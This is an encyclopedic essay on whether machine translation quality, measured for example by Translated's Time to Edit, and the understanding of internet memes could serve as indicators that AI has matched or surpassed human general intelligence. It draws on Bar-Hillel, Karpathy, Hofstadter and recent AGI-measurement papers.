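# Machine translation and meme comprehension as signs that AI has surpassed humans

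## What it means for AI to surpass humans, and what an indicator must show

People have proposed machine translation and the understanding of internet memes as signs that artificial intelligence (AI) has matched or overtaken humans in general. Such a sign is an *indicator*, a task or measurement whose result people take as evidence about a wider capability that they do not measure directly. Doctors use body temperature as an indicator of infection, but a fever can have other causes and some infections bring no fever, so the usefulness of a reading depends on how closely fever and infection are linked. For AI, the wider capability is skill across most mental work, and it is an open question how closely success at one task goes with success at the rest.

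### Why people look for a single sign

Testing the wider capability directly takes a lot of work. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) conclude that nobody can list every task a sufficiently general system could do, so any set of tests would continually need new tasks. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving AI systems and a large sample of people the same unpublished tests of ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition. Testing a single task takes much less work, and outsiders can understand the result.

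There is also a social reason to want an agreed sign for AI. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later variations, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky thinks people held back because they feared looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, yet people walk out when they hear it because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too. An agreed sign for AI would likewise let people act without fear of looking foolish. Yudkowsky argues that none will come, since after any feat someone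 can say that the task was easier than it looked.

### AGI, superhuman capability and singularity

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as a person. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to Burnell and colleagues. Some definitions set a higher standard than others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The charter of the AI company OpenAI describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Suleyman and Bhaskar's definition, listed in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires AI to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*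 (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, therefore treats AGI as a family of concepts with no single threshold.

Surpassing humans is a stronger condition than matching them. *Superhuman general capability* means performing better than humans across most cognitive tasks. The breadth is essential because some AI systems are already superhuman at a single task. Morris and colleagues give the examples of the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold, each of which outperforms every human at its task. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence, a still stronger condition, as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

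*Singularity* usually means the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change accelerates. Change would accelerate because an AI could do AI research without human help and build a better successor, which would then do the same. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system that can do this "recursive AI" and define it separately from AGI.

### The two proposals

A machine translation system turns a text in one language into a text in another that should carry the same meaning and suit the same use. To do this well, it must work out what ambiguous words refer to and find wording that native readers accept. In 2022 Translated, a company that sells professional translation, presented this task as a measure of AI progress. Its *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* links translation to AGI by arguing that translating requires an accurate model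 of reality more than any other narrow task does. The company tracks Time to Edit, the seconds per word that a professional spends checking and correcting machine output. It defines "singularity" as the point at which top professionals take no longer to check a machine's translation than to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes. Reaching that point would mean that AI had matched top translators at translation. Time to Edit measures no other ability, so the link to AGI depends entirely on the argument that translation requires an accurate model of reality.

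An internet meme is an image, usually with a short caption, that people copy, alter and share online, mostly as a joke. Many memes reuse a template. "Distracted Boyfriend" is a photograph of a man turning to admire a passing woman while his girlfriend glares at him. People label the three figures, so the man might become a student, the girlfriend an essay due tomorrow and the passer-by a video game. To get the joke, a reader has to recognise the situation, apply the labels and know something about students. In *AI Cannot Understand Memes*, Priyadarshini and Cotton (2022) propose memes as a line between human and machine intelligence and as a possible kind of Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. They argue that memes multiply endlessly and change meaning with context and culture, so a learning system has no stable pattern to learn. It is less clear what would count as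 passing. They doubt that AI can comprehend memes "with 100% efficiency", but people can't either, since most of us miss jokes from unfamiliar countries or hobbies. A fairer standard would be to explain unfamiliar memes as accurately as people who know the culture behind them.

### Proof, disproof and warning

A task is *necessary* for general capability if any system that fails it must lack the capability, and *sufficient* if any system that passes it must have the capability. Morris and colleagues apply this distinction to five tests that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed for AGI, including understanding a film and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. They write that failing some of these tests may show that a system is not an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing them would be enough.

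Neither translation nor meme comprehension is necessary for AGI or superhuman general capability. Both concern *most* cognitive tasks, so a system could fail any one of them and still qualify. Most adults cannot translate Polish into Korean, and nobody doubts their general intelligence because of it. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI. The system fails two tasks, and its makers reply, fairly, that most people cannot do them either. Morris and colleagues would disqualify a system only for failing at things that people can typically do. By that rule, failing to understand memes is stronger evidence against a system than failing to translate, since far more people can follow a popular meme than can translate a contract.

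It also matters whether an indicator appears while general capability is still some way off, as an early warning, or only when that capability arrives. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, want early warnings because it may be too late to prevent harm once a technology is in use. They propose that experts from several fields list milestones, draw an arrow from each milestone to those it helps bring about, and pick out the ones that underpin many others. They call these "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. In one of their examples, multi-layered learning and a training method called stochastic gradient descent arguably laid the foundation for fast progress in image recognition, speech recognition and translation. Translation in this example is a result of a general advance, not a milestone that leads to one.

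AI researchers have named other milestones. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked participants what evidence would considerably change their views. The concrete near-term sign that came up most often was coding ability, mentioned eight times in the 22 transcripts that cover the question.

The company Translated claims that the falling trend in its measure shows AI is getting close to surpassing humans, and that the end of the trend will show it has done so. A meme test with a single pass mark could show only that AI had surpassed humans, with no advance warning.

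### False alarms and missed detections

A *false alarm* occurs when a system meets the indicator but general capability has not passed the human level. A *missed detection* occurs when general capability has passed the human level but no system has met the indicator.

We should expect false alarms because people do not know in advance how much thought a task requires, or how far a machine can get with simple methods. As Yudkowsky points out, the first impressive tasks that machines master will therefore be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. Some people once expected that a computer chess champion would require progress towards AGI. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the main lesson was that a machine can play superb chess with techniques that do not carry over to much else. Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board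 game Go, because its methods looked relatively general. The methods a system uses to pass a test can therefore matter as much as the result.

A system may also score well because of its training data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises François Chollet's 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can give a system skill by using enough data, without giving it any general reasoning ability. In the extreme case, called contamination, the data includes the test items or explanations of them. Both worries apply to translation and memes because so much material on them is online.

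An AI system's language skill can exceed its overall ability. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, on ten abilities worth ten points each. It got full marks for reading and writing but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what it learns from new experience. Its total was 57 out of 100. An indicator based only on reading and writing could have signaled that GPT-5 had surpassed humans.

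An indicator can fail to detect that AI has surpassed humans if it sets too high a standard or tests a peripheral skill. No system will ever understand memes perfectly, however good it becomes at everything else. And a system could outdo people in medicine, law and engineering while still translating poetry less well than the best living translator.

### Which humans?

The *human baseline* is the group of people researchers compare a system against. Suppose a program translates better than 80% of working professionals. It beats bilingual amateurs and the median professional but loses to the best professionals. The headlines "AI surpasses human translators" and "AI still behind human translators" would both be true, because they use different baselines.

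Morris and colleagues rate AI systems against skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. They count only people who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing compares the system with adults who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues want to measure general faculties rather than specialist skills, so they prefer a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That baseline would not work for translation, because almost nobody in such a sample could attempt to translate Polish into Korean, and a crude dictionary program would rank near the top. Skilled translators are the sensible comparison, though beating them reveals little about how a system compares with people in general.

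Skilled people are harder to identify for memes. A meme can mean different things in different cultures, as Priyadarshini and Cotton note, so a panel of experts on one forum's jokes may lack expertise in another's.

A low human baseline makes a false alarm more likely, while a very high one makes it more likely that a real advance will be missed. The highest baseline, the best human score in a sample, is also the hardest to measure because, as Burnell and colleagues observe, its uncertainty is hard to quantify. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point at all, since there is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of resources. This is a serious objection to using the phrase as a formal definition, but an indicator can still meet it if its proposers specify the people, the texts and the working conditions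 before the test.

### How much a pass should change the estimate

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the cost of false alarms visible. The numbers that follow are illustrative and describe no real system. Suppose an observer gives a 10% chance that a certain system has superhuman general capability, and believes that a system with that capability would pass the indicator with probability 0.95. Let *f* be the probability that a narrower system passes. After a pass, the observer's estimate should be

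P(superhuman | pass) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × *f*)

Of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be generally superhuman and 900 would be narrower. Of the 100 superhuman systems, 95 would pass. If *f* is 0.6, 540 of the narrower systems would pass too, so only 95 of the 635 passes, about 15%, would come from superhuman systems. If *f* is 0.05, only 45 narrower systems would pass, and superhuman systems would account for 95 of the 140 passes, about 68%.

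| Chance that a narrower system passes (*f*) | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 15% | 1.4% |
| 0.20 | 35% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 68% | 0.6% |

The 0.95 affects the value of a pass much less than *f* does. Raising it to 1, with *f* at 0.6, moves the estimate only from 15% to 16%. Lowering it to 0.70, with *f* at 0.05, still gives an estimate of 61%. The value of a pass therefore depends mostly on how easily a narrower system can pass. In chess, people had assumed that *f* was small, and Deep Blue showed that it was large.

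The last column depends on the 0.95. If the test is so hard that a superhuman system would pass only half the time, a failure with *f* at 0.05 lowers the estimate from 10% to about 5.5%, so failing is only weak evidence that a system is not superhuman.

Sarma and colleagues prefer combining several imperfect signals to trusting a single metric, and the arithmetic partly supports this. Two independent indicators, each with *f* at 0.6, together raise the probability from 10% to about 22%. But translation and meme comprehension may well not be independent. If a broad command of language and popular culture lets a system pass both tests, the second pass adds little evidence to the first.

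## Theoretical arguments that translation and humour require general intelligence

People who proposed translation and humour as signs of general intelligence expected narrower systems to fail at them, because both tasks draw on a lot of everyday knowledge about objects and people. Their oldest arguments concern programs that followed hand-written rules.

### The box in the pen

In 1952 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was, by his own account, probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers, many of whom expected a working system soon. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) urged them to give up on fully automatic high-quality translation, which would match an experienced translator's work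 without needing human correction. He believed he had something close to a proof that this was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

Six years earlier, in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), he had pointed out that translating a novel well takes imagination and some knowledge of the author's life and of the society in the book. The example in his appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), is much humbler. A boy called John is looking for his toy box. He finds it, and the story goes on: "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel allowed "pen" just two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure in which small children play. Hardly any language would have one word for both, so a translator must choose. English speakers choose the playpen at once. Spelled out, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

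1. Grammar does not settle the matter, since either kind of pen can follow "in the".
2. A thing that is in something else has to fit inside it, so the pen must be larger than the box.
3. Toy boxes are much larger than writing pens and smaller than playpens.
4. The story seems to describe an ordinary day. In a fairy tale or a dream a box might fit inside a fountain pen, but nothing here suggests one.

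The third step is a fact about the sizes of objects, and none of the dictionaries or programs of 1960 supplied it.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, had suggested that enough neighbouring words would always reveal the meaning of an ambiguous one. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, who use their own knowledge. In his example, a program that links "pen" with "inkstand" will correctly choose the French word *plume* for "The pen was in the inkstand". It will wrongly choose *plume* again for "The inkstand was in the pen", because the neighbouring words are the same.

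When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they usually asked why one could not simply give the machine the missing facts. He thought this was hopeless because the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" with an endless number of facts. Someone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them all. A translation machine would therefore need to make everyday inferences as well as store facts, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do that.

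Bar-Hillel also distrusted extrapolation from early progress. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have a few tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 renderings remain, and the job looks almost done. He compared this impression to a mistake others had called the "80% fallacy". He expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the first four fifths, and a few per cent to be impossible for anyone.

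Bar-Hillel recommended that machines and human post-editors share the work. He also warned against programs that pick whichever rendering is most frequent, since they would produce smooth text whose errors a reader might never notice. By 1962 he thought it quite certain that unaided machines would never approach qualified translators, even on scientific texts. Bar-Hillel (1962) did mention one way out, a radical change in the whole approach. In his 1960 survey he had hinted at what that change might be, writing that machines unable to learn "in a sophisticated sense" would never translate consistently well. Today's systems do learn, from enormous quantities of text, without anyone entering facts such as the sizes of toy boxes by hand.

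Bar-Hillel did not propose translation as a test of machine intelligence, but his argument implies that it could be one. If good translation requires everyday knowledge and inference, then a machine that translates well must have both.

### What "AI-complete" means

In the 1980s researchers began calling such problems *AI-complete*, meaning that only a system with general human-level intelligence could solve them. The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo usually gets the credit for the term. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, lists computer vision and natural language understanding as examples. Researchers soon counted translation as AI-complete too, for the reasons Bar-Hillel had given. The company Translated follows the same tradition in claiming that translation is the problem closest to AGI.

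The term "AI-complete" was modelled on *NP-complete*, which has an exact mathematical meaning. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as finding a timetable without clashes. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly convert every other problem in the class into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of NP. Mathematicians have proved such conversions for thousands of problems. No one has a comparable proof for AI-completeness, because there is no agreed list of the problems that intelligence solves.

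One might convert other kinds of questions into translation problems as follows. In the sentence "The bottle would not fit in the bag because it was too small," a French translator must render "it" as *il* if it refers to the bag (*le sac*) and as *elle* if it refers to the bottle (*la bouteille*). The correct pronoun here is *il*, but it would be *elle* if "small" were changed to "big." With some ingenuity, a writer could make the pronoun depend on a question in chemistry or law. A machine that always chose correctly would then be able to answer those questions too.

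No human translator could do that, however. A translator faced with such a sentence would look up the answer, ask the author or find a wording that avoids the pronoun. Perfect translation in this sense is therefore well above the human level, and a system could match the best professionals without it. The term "AI-complete" is also an analogy with NP-completeness, which concerns the hardest cases of a problem. Ordinary software solves many everyday instances of NP-complete problems in seconds. Similarly, most contracts and news reports may be easy to translate even if translation is AI-complete.

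### Why jokes seemed to need a mind like ours

Many modern theories of humour start from *incongruity*, a clash between what the audience expects and what it gets. A clash alone is only puzzling. In psychologist Jerry Suls's 1972 two-stage account, people find a joke funny when they reach a *resolution* by discovering a reading under which the clashing part makes sense.

In an old joke, a man hopes to die peacefully in his sleep, like his grandfather, and not screaming, like the passengers in his grandfather's car. Listeners first imagine an old man in bed, then realise from the screaming passengers that he fell asleep at the wheel. To get the joke, they need to know that drivers have to stay awake, which is the kind of fact Bar-Hillel had in mind. A reader of his sentence only has to find the right meaning of "pen", but someone explaining a joke must also know which wrong meaning most listeners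 will think of first.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, connected jokes with learning in his 1980 paper *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious*. He argued that common-sense reasoning often goes wrong, so people have to learn which lines of thought to suppress, using mental mechanisms he called "censors". Sigmund Freud had used the same idea to explain jokes about sex and aggression, and Minsky extended it to nonsense. In an example he took from Freud, a man orders a cake, swaps it for a glass of liqueur and tries to leave without paying. The man won't pay for the drink because he gave the cake in exchange, and he won't pay for the cake because he didn't eat it. Each step sounds acceptable, but the conclusion is absurd. Minsky thought such jokes help people learn to recognise and block bad reasoning.

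Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams developed a related theory in their 2011 book *Inside Jokes*. People don't have time to check everything they assume, so they often form false beliefs. They propose that mirth is the brain's reward for catching one of these beliefs. In their account, the belief must have entered the person's thinking unnoticed and been taken as true, and the person must then discover that it is false without much distress. In the joke about the grandfather, the false belief is that he died in bed.

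If jokes depend on listeners holding a false belief, a machine that could identify that belief in any joke would need to know what people take for granted on any subject. Oliviero Stock and Carlo Strapparava, who in the early 2000s built a program that invented comic meanings for acronyms, described humour as AI-complete. But a program could identify the false belief and explain how listeners came to hold it without feeling mirth.

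### A photograph, a cartoon contest and memes

In 2010 a photographer caught President Barack Obama secretly pressing his foot on a scale while an aide weighed himself. Two years later the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the picture to explain why he was gloomy about his field. Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, tried to list everything a viewer works out in the half second before laughing:

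| What the viewer works out | What it takes |
| --- | --- |
| Several people are standing in a hallway | Recognising people and places |
| Three mirrors are on view, so some of the people are reflections | Knowing what mirrors do |
| One of the men is Obama, although his face covers only a few pixels | Recognising faces, with help from the suits around him |
| Another man is on a scale, which hardly shows against the background | Reading his pose and knowing how people use objects |
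| Obama has a foot on the edge of the scale | Seeing the scene in three dimensions |
| The scale will show too high a weight | Knowing that it measures the force on it |
| The man on the scale has no idea | Working out what he can see and feel |
| The reading will soon confuse him | Knowing that people worry about their weight, and predicting the next few seconds |
| The people behind find his coming confusion funny | Reasoning about what people think of another person's thoughts |
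| The prank is funnier because a president is playing it | Knowing how people of high status usually behave |

Karpathy thought the pixels were the smallest part of the problem. Nearly everything in the right-hand column is prior knowledge, and he could not see where a computer would get the data to learn things such as how a scale works. In the standard tests of the time, programs put one label on a whole image or drew boxes around objects. He doubted that more data and better learning algorithms would be enough, and suspected that a machine might need a body and years of experience.

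The table shows how much goes into getting a joke, but a viewer doesn't need all of it. Karpathy laughed at the photograph even though he wrongly described its setting as a hallway. The caption reproduced in *Revisiting Karpathy's “State of Computer Vision and AI”* (Eversberg, 2024) places the scene in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas.

In May 2022 Roman Ring, a researcher at DeepMind, showed the photograph to Flamingo, a model that answers questions about images. The Decoder's *Deepmind gives a taste of Google's possible answer to ChatGPT* quotes Karpathy as calling the result "not exactly convincing, but cute". He objected to wrong answers and to questions that steered the model heavily, though he thought the system was clearly on track to get the joke. The picture was already a weak test by then, because Karpathy's own explanation had been online for almost ten years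 and a model trained on it could repeat the ten inferences without making any of them.

The investor Albert Wenger proposed a humour test for AGI in his blog post *Cartoon Humor Test for AGI* (Continuations, 2019). Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. In Wenger's test, a machine would explain why the proposed captions are funny and then write a good one of its own. He thought consistently good explanations would be a strong indication of AGI and much harder to fake than the conversation in a Turing test. He gave no pass mark and did not say which people the machine should match. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) later turned the contest into a benchmark.

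Danilo Petrassi, who studies digital culture at the University of Macerata, argues in *Memes as an Antidote to AI Hegemony* (2025) that creating memes takes an intuitive cultural understanding that AI cannot achieve. He says memes get their meaning from shared experience and from events that change by the week, while AI recombines patterns in old data. Priyadarshini and Cotton give similar reasons for their claim that memes will always defeat AI.

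Petrassi made five pairs of memes on Imgflip, writing one meme in each pair himself and having the site's AI tool write the other on the same template. His "Distracted Boyfriend" meme showed society neglecting environmental crises for trivial concerns, while the AI's version, prompted only with "rich people", was literal and flat. His meme about the band Oasis referred to its recent reunion, which the AI's version did not. His McDonald's meme showed a dilemma that customers would recognise, while the AI's version was generic. He saw little difference between the memes in the last two pairs, where the prompts were "Memes" and "Mark Zuckerberg".

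Petrassi's comparison was lopsided because he started from a finished idea, gave the AI only a word or two, and then judged his own work against the machine's. He acknowledges that humour is subjective and that more advanced systems might do better, which is hard to reconcile with his use of "cannot". His general argument also overlooks what can be learned second-hand. He blames the McDonald's failure partly on AI's lack of taste in food, but people laugh at memes about jobs they have never had and places they have never visited, because they have read or heard about them. Similarly, a system that can search the web can find out about a band's reunion on the day it is announced.

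### From perfect performance to a test score

Bar-Hillel and Karpathy described what a machine would need to succeed every time. A test measures how often it succeeds on a sample, so it could score well without meeting their requirements. Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how common sentences like his example were, and that a whole article might contain none.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *h* be the share of sentences that require knowledge of the world. Suppose a program has no such knowledge, translates all the other sentences correctly and guesses right on a share *g* of the hard ones. Its expected score is

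1 − *h*(1 − *g*)

A program can get a very high score while lacking the knowledge that made the task seem so demanding. For example, if one sentence in fifty is hard, and the program gets all the easy ones right and guesses correctly on half the hard ones, it will score 99%. With the same hypothetical proportion, a random test of 100 sentences has a 13% chance (0.98 to the power of 100) of containing no hard sentences.

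Testers can choose only hard sentences, which helps, but a program may still use a shortcut that its designers did not foresee. In Bar-Hillel's story the words "toy" and "John" appear close to "pen", and texts that mention toys and small boys probably mention playpens more often than fountain pens. A program could use this association to choose the right meaning without knowing anything about size. His inkstand pair is a better test because it uses the same words and changes only which object contains the other. Both examples have been in print since 1960, so a modern model may well have been trained on the answers.

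Chess is the best-known case of an unforeseen shortcut. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat every human at chess would have general intelligence. The way people play gave his view some support. Grandmasters can see without calculating that a bishop is weak or an ending is drawn, much as anyone can see that a meeting is going badly. But Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second and scoring them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with grandmasters' help. Hofstadter had wrongly assumed that a program would have to play the way humans do.

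Chess has fixed rules and a board of 64 squares, so a computer can work out what follows from a move. Translation offers no such shortcut, because no one can list what might follow from a sentence about a toy box. Machines instead learned to translate from text, and how far that learning generalises depends on the system. The dedicated translation programs of the 2010s could only translate, so a high score from one of them would have wrongly suggested general intelligence, as success at chess did. A large language model learns to predict text of every sort, and it gains the ability to translate along with abilities to answer questions, write programs and explain jokes. A good translation from such a model is better evidence of general capability, but an observer can also test those other abilities directly and then has less need to infer them from translation.

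### Hofstadter's changes of mind

Hofstadter has written about chess, translation and language models for more than forty years, and his views show how hard it is to say in advance what a task requires. After Deep Blue, he kept his theory of thinking but stopped treating chess as a sign of it. The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013) quotes his complaint that "very few people are interested in how human intelligence works". He thought AI researchers now wanted machines that performed well by any means.

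In 2018 Hofstadter also complained that Google Translate and similar programs still lacked "understanding". James Somers recalls the remark in his *New Yorker* essay *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking* (2025) and dates the change in Hofstadter's views to OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, which in Somers's judgment could translate as well as an expert.

*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes a podcast interview in which Hofstadter described the change. He had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. Then they reached one supposedly unreachable goal after another, including chess, Go, translation, answering difficult questions and even writing poetry. He was especially surprised that "deep thinking" could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction, because he had always considered loops central to the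 mind. In June 2023 he still thought the systems made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but he guessed that they might overtake us in five years, or perhaps twenty, and found the prospect terrifying. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (Mill, 2023) quotes him that same year calling models such as GPT-4 "repellent", partly because they flood the world with fakery.

Hofstadter made two statements in 2025 that seem to conflict. In July, Marcus's *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* included Hofstadter's letter to a reader who believed chatbots had become conscious. He saw nothing like genuine thinking in the chatbot passages the reader had sent, only glib talk by systems that had absorbed thousands of stories about conscious robots. To show what would impress him, he enclosed a piece based on *Le Ton beau de Marot*, his 1997 book about translation. Yet in November Somers quoted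 him as saying that language models do things "very much like thinking". "You could say they are thinking, just in a somewhat alien way," he added.

Hofstadter's two statements are easier to reconcile if thinking is separated from consciousness. The letter is mostly about consciousness. For Hofstadter, being an "I" involves joy, suffering and a fear of death, and fluent talk about those things is poor evidence of having them. His remark to Somers is about what the systems can do. Some tension remains, because in the letter he also denies that there is any "genuine thinking" in the passages. But he no longer regards good performance as a trick like Deep Blue's, which is a large change from his view in 2018.

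The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) observes in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are well enough defined to judge, and that nobody had to build in self-reference, which readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* came away thinking was the secret of intelligence. The models can discuss self-reference better than most people can, but they learned to do so as a by-product of training. Theorists had identified an ability that intelligent systems would have but wrongly assumed that engineers would have to build it in, much as Bar-Hillel did with encyclopaedic knowledge.

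### Whether success on new cases is understanding

The chess precedent raises the suspicion that any machine success, however impressive, is a shortcut. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. It would talk like an intelligent person but only look up its replies. The example shows that behaving intelligently does not logically guarantee intelligence. Such a machine could never exist, however, because even an hour of conversation can go in more ways than there are atoms in the universe to store them. A real system that handles new sentences must therefore rely on regularities it found in old ones.

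Some people think that understanding consists of finding such regularities. Somers takes the idea from Eric Baum's 2003 book *What Is Thought?*, which equates understanding with compression. A line through a cloud of points takes up much less room than the points, and it predicts where new points will fall. The writer Ted Chiang, who is sceptical of chatbots, gave a clearer example. The best way to compress a file containing millions of sums is to write a calculator program, which can also do sums that were never in the file. A downloaded copy of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, is about one six-hundredth the size of the text it learned from, so it cannot have stored all of it word for word, although it may well have stored famous passages.

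The reply is quite persuasive when applied to Bar-Hillel's example. Suppose a system translates the inkstand pair correctly, and does the same for cellos, matchboxes, aquariums and hundreds of other objects in combinations nobody has written down before. It would be hard to name a fact about relative size that it didn't understand. Even if it used only statistics, those statistics would contain the knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought no machine could have.

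In the Quanta Magazine interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell maintains that AI does not think or reason as humans do and that researchers need better ways to measure what it does. According to Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), some people believe that language models have passed the Turing test and are therefore showing signs of intelligence, others believe that they have passed it without being intelligent, and others believe that they have not passed it.

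Much of this dispute need not be resolved to measure capability. If a system succeeds across the full range of new cases, it has the capability, whether or not it thinks as people do. The harder problem is determining which other abilities that success demonstrates. Translating new sentences on every subject would show that a system has wide knowledge and can draw everyday inferences, which is more than success at chess showed. But because translating a page doesn't require carrying out a project over several months or learning from experience, it would not show that the system can do either.

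## Production records: the time translators spend correcting machine output

The time professional translators spend post-editing (checking and correcting machine output) is a rough measure of how much work the machine leaves them. The company Translated adopted this time as its standard measure of machine translation quality in 2011. Its chief executive, Marco Trombetti, presented the trend at a conference in Orlando in 2022, and that December Translated (2022) announced that it had for the first time measured how fast AI was approaching singularity. Because the data come from paid work on new texts, developers cannot train a system on the test items beforehand.

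### How Time to Edit works

Translators who work for the company use Matecat, an online editor that shows them a text one segment at a time, usually a sentence, with a machine translation to accept or change. Time to Edit (TTE) for a segment is

TTE = seconds spent on the segment / words in the source segment

A translator who spends 36 seconds correcting an 18-word sentence has a time to edit (TTE) of 2 seconds per word. Translated drew on records of more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. The company picks freelancers with T-Rank, a program that ranks them on over 30 factors, such as past performance and subject knowledge.

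Only some of these edits count towards the published average. The company kept finished jobs of high quality, in sentences for which the translator had no stored human translation to reuse. It kept only work into English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, for which there is plenty of training data. It then removed four kinds of material:

| Removed | Translated's reason | Likely effect on the average |
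| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences the translator left unchanged | They give no information about editing time | Raises it |
| Sentences that took more than ten seconds a word | They suggest an interruption or unusual difficulty | Lowers it |
| Jobs for large customers | Customised systems do far better than average on them | Raises it |
| Conversions between varieties of one language, such as British and American English | They are not typical translation | Probably raises it |

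The company defines "singularity" as the point when translators spend one second per word correcting machine output, which it assumes is the time a top professional needs to check a colleague's flawless translation.

### A line from 3.5 seconds to one

In 2015 leading translators took about 3.5 seconds per word to check and correct machine suggestions, according to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023). By the time of the announcement they took about 2 seconds. Translated describes the decline as surprisingly linear, and extending the line takes only two steps:

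(3.5 − 2.0) / (2022 − 2015) ≈ 0.21 seconds a year

(2.0 − 1.0) / 0.21 ≈ 4.7 years

This puts the one-second mark around 2027, close to the "around five years" that TNW reported in January 2023. If rounding put each average off by a tenth of a second, the line could reach one second anywhere from about 2026 to 2028.

The company explains the straight line by saying that each step towards human quality takes exponentially more resources than the one before, while computing power, training data and the efficiency of algorithms have also grown exponentially. The forecast therefore assumes that this growth continues and that the resources needed for each step do not start to rise faster.

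TTE cannot keep falling in a straight line, because it would reach zero around 2031 and checking a sentence always takes some time. Translated assumes that the decline will not flatten before TTE reaches one second, but progress could slow as it nears that goal. Between 2015 and 2022, the excess over one second fell by 60%, from 2.5 to 1.0. If it fell by another 60% every seven years, TTE would still be 1.4 seconds in 2029 and about 1.2 in 2036. This curve and the straight line share the same 2015 and 2022 values and differ by less than 0.2 seconds halfway between them, so it would take precise yearly averages to tell which one the data follow.

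Trombetti expected machine translation to reach the threshold within the decade "at least for the top 10 languages in a context of average complexity". He said it had already done so in a few languages and specialised fields, and might never do so for some rare languages. If he is right, there is no single date of "singularity", and machine translation had reached the threshold in some areas by January 2023, when nobody would have said that AI had overtaken humans in general.

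### Why time, and why translation

Developers usually score translations automatically. BLEU, the best-known method, counts how many short runs of words a machine translation shares with a human one, while COMET uses a neural network to rate a translation's quality. Another common measure, edit distance, counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. The translation company Translated objects that these scores miss the mental effort of correction. A translator may need a long time to notice and understand a mistake that takes one keystroke to fix, but edit distance would record only a tiny change.

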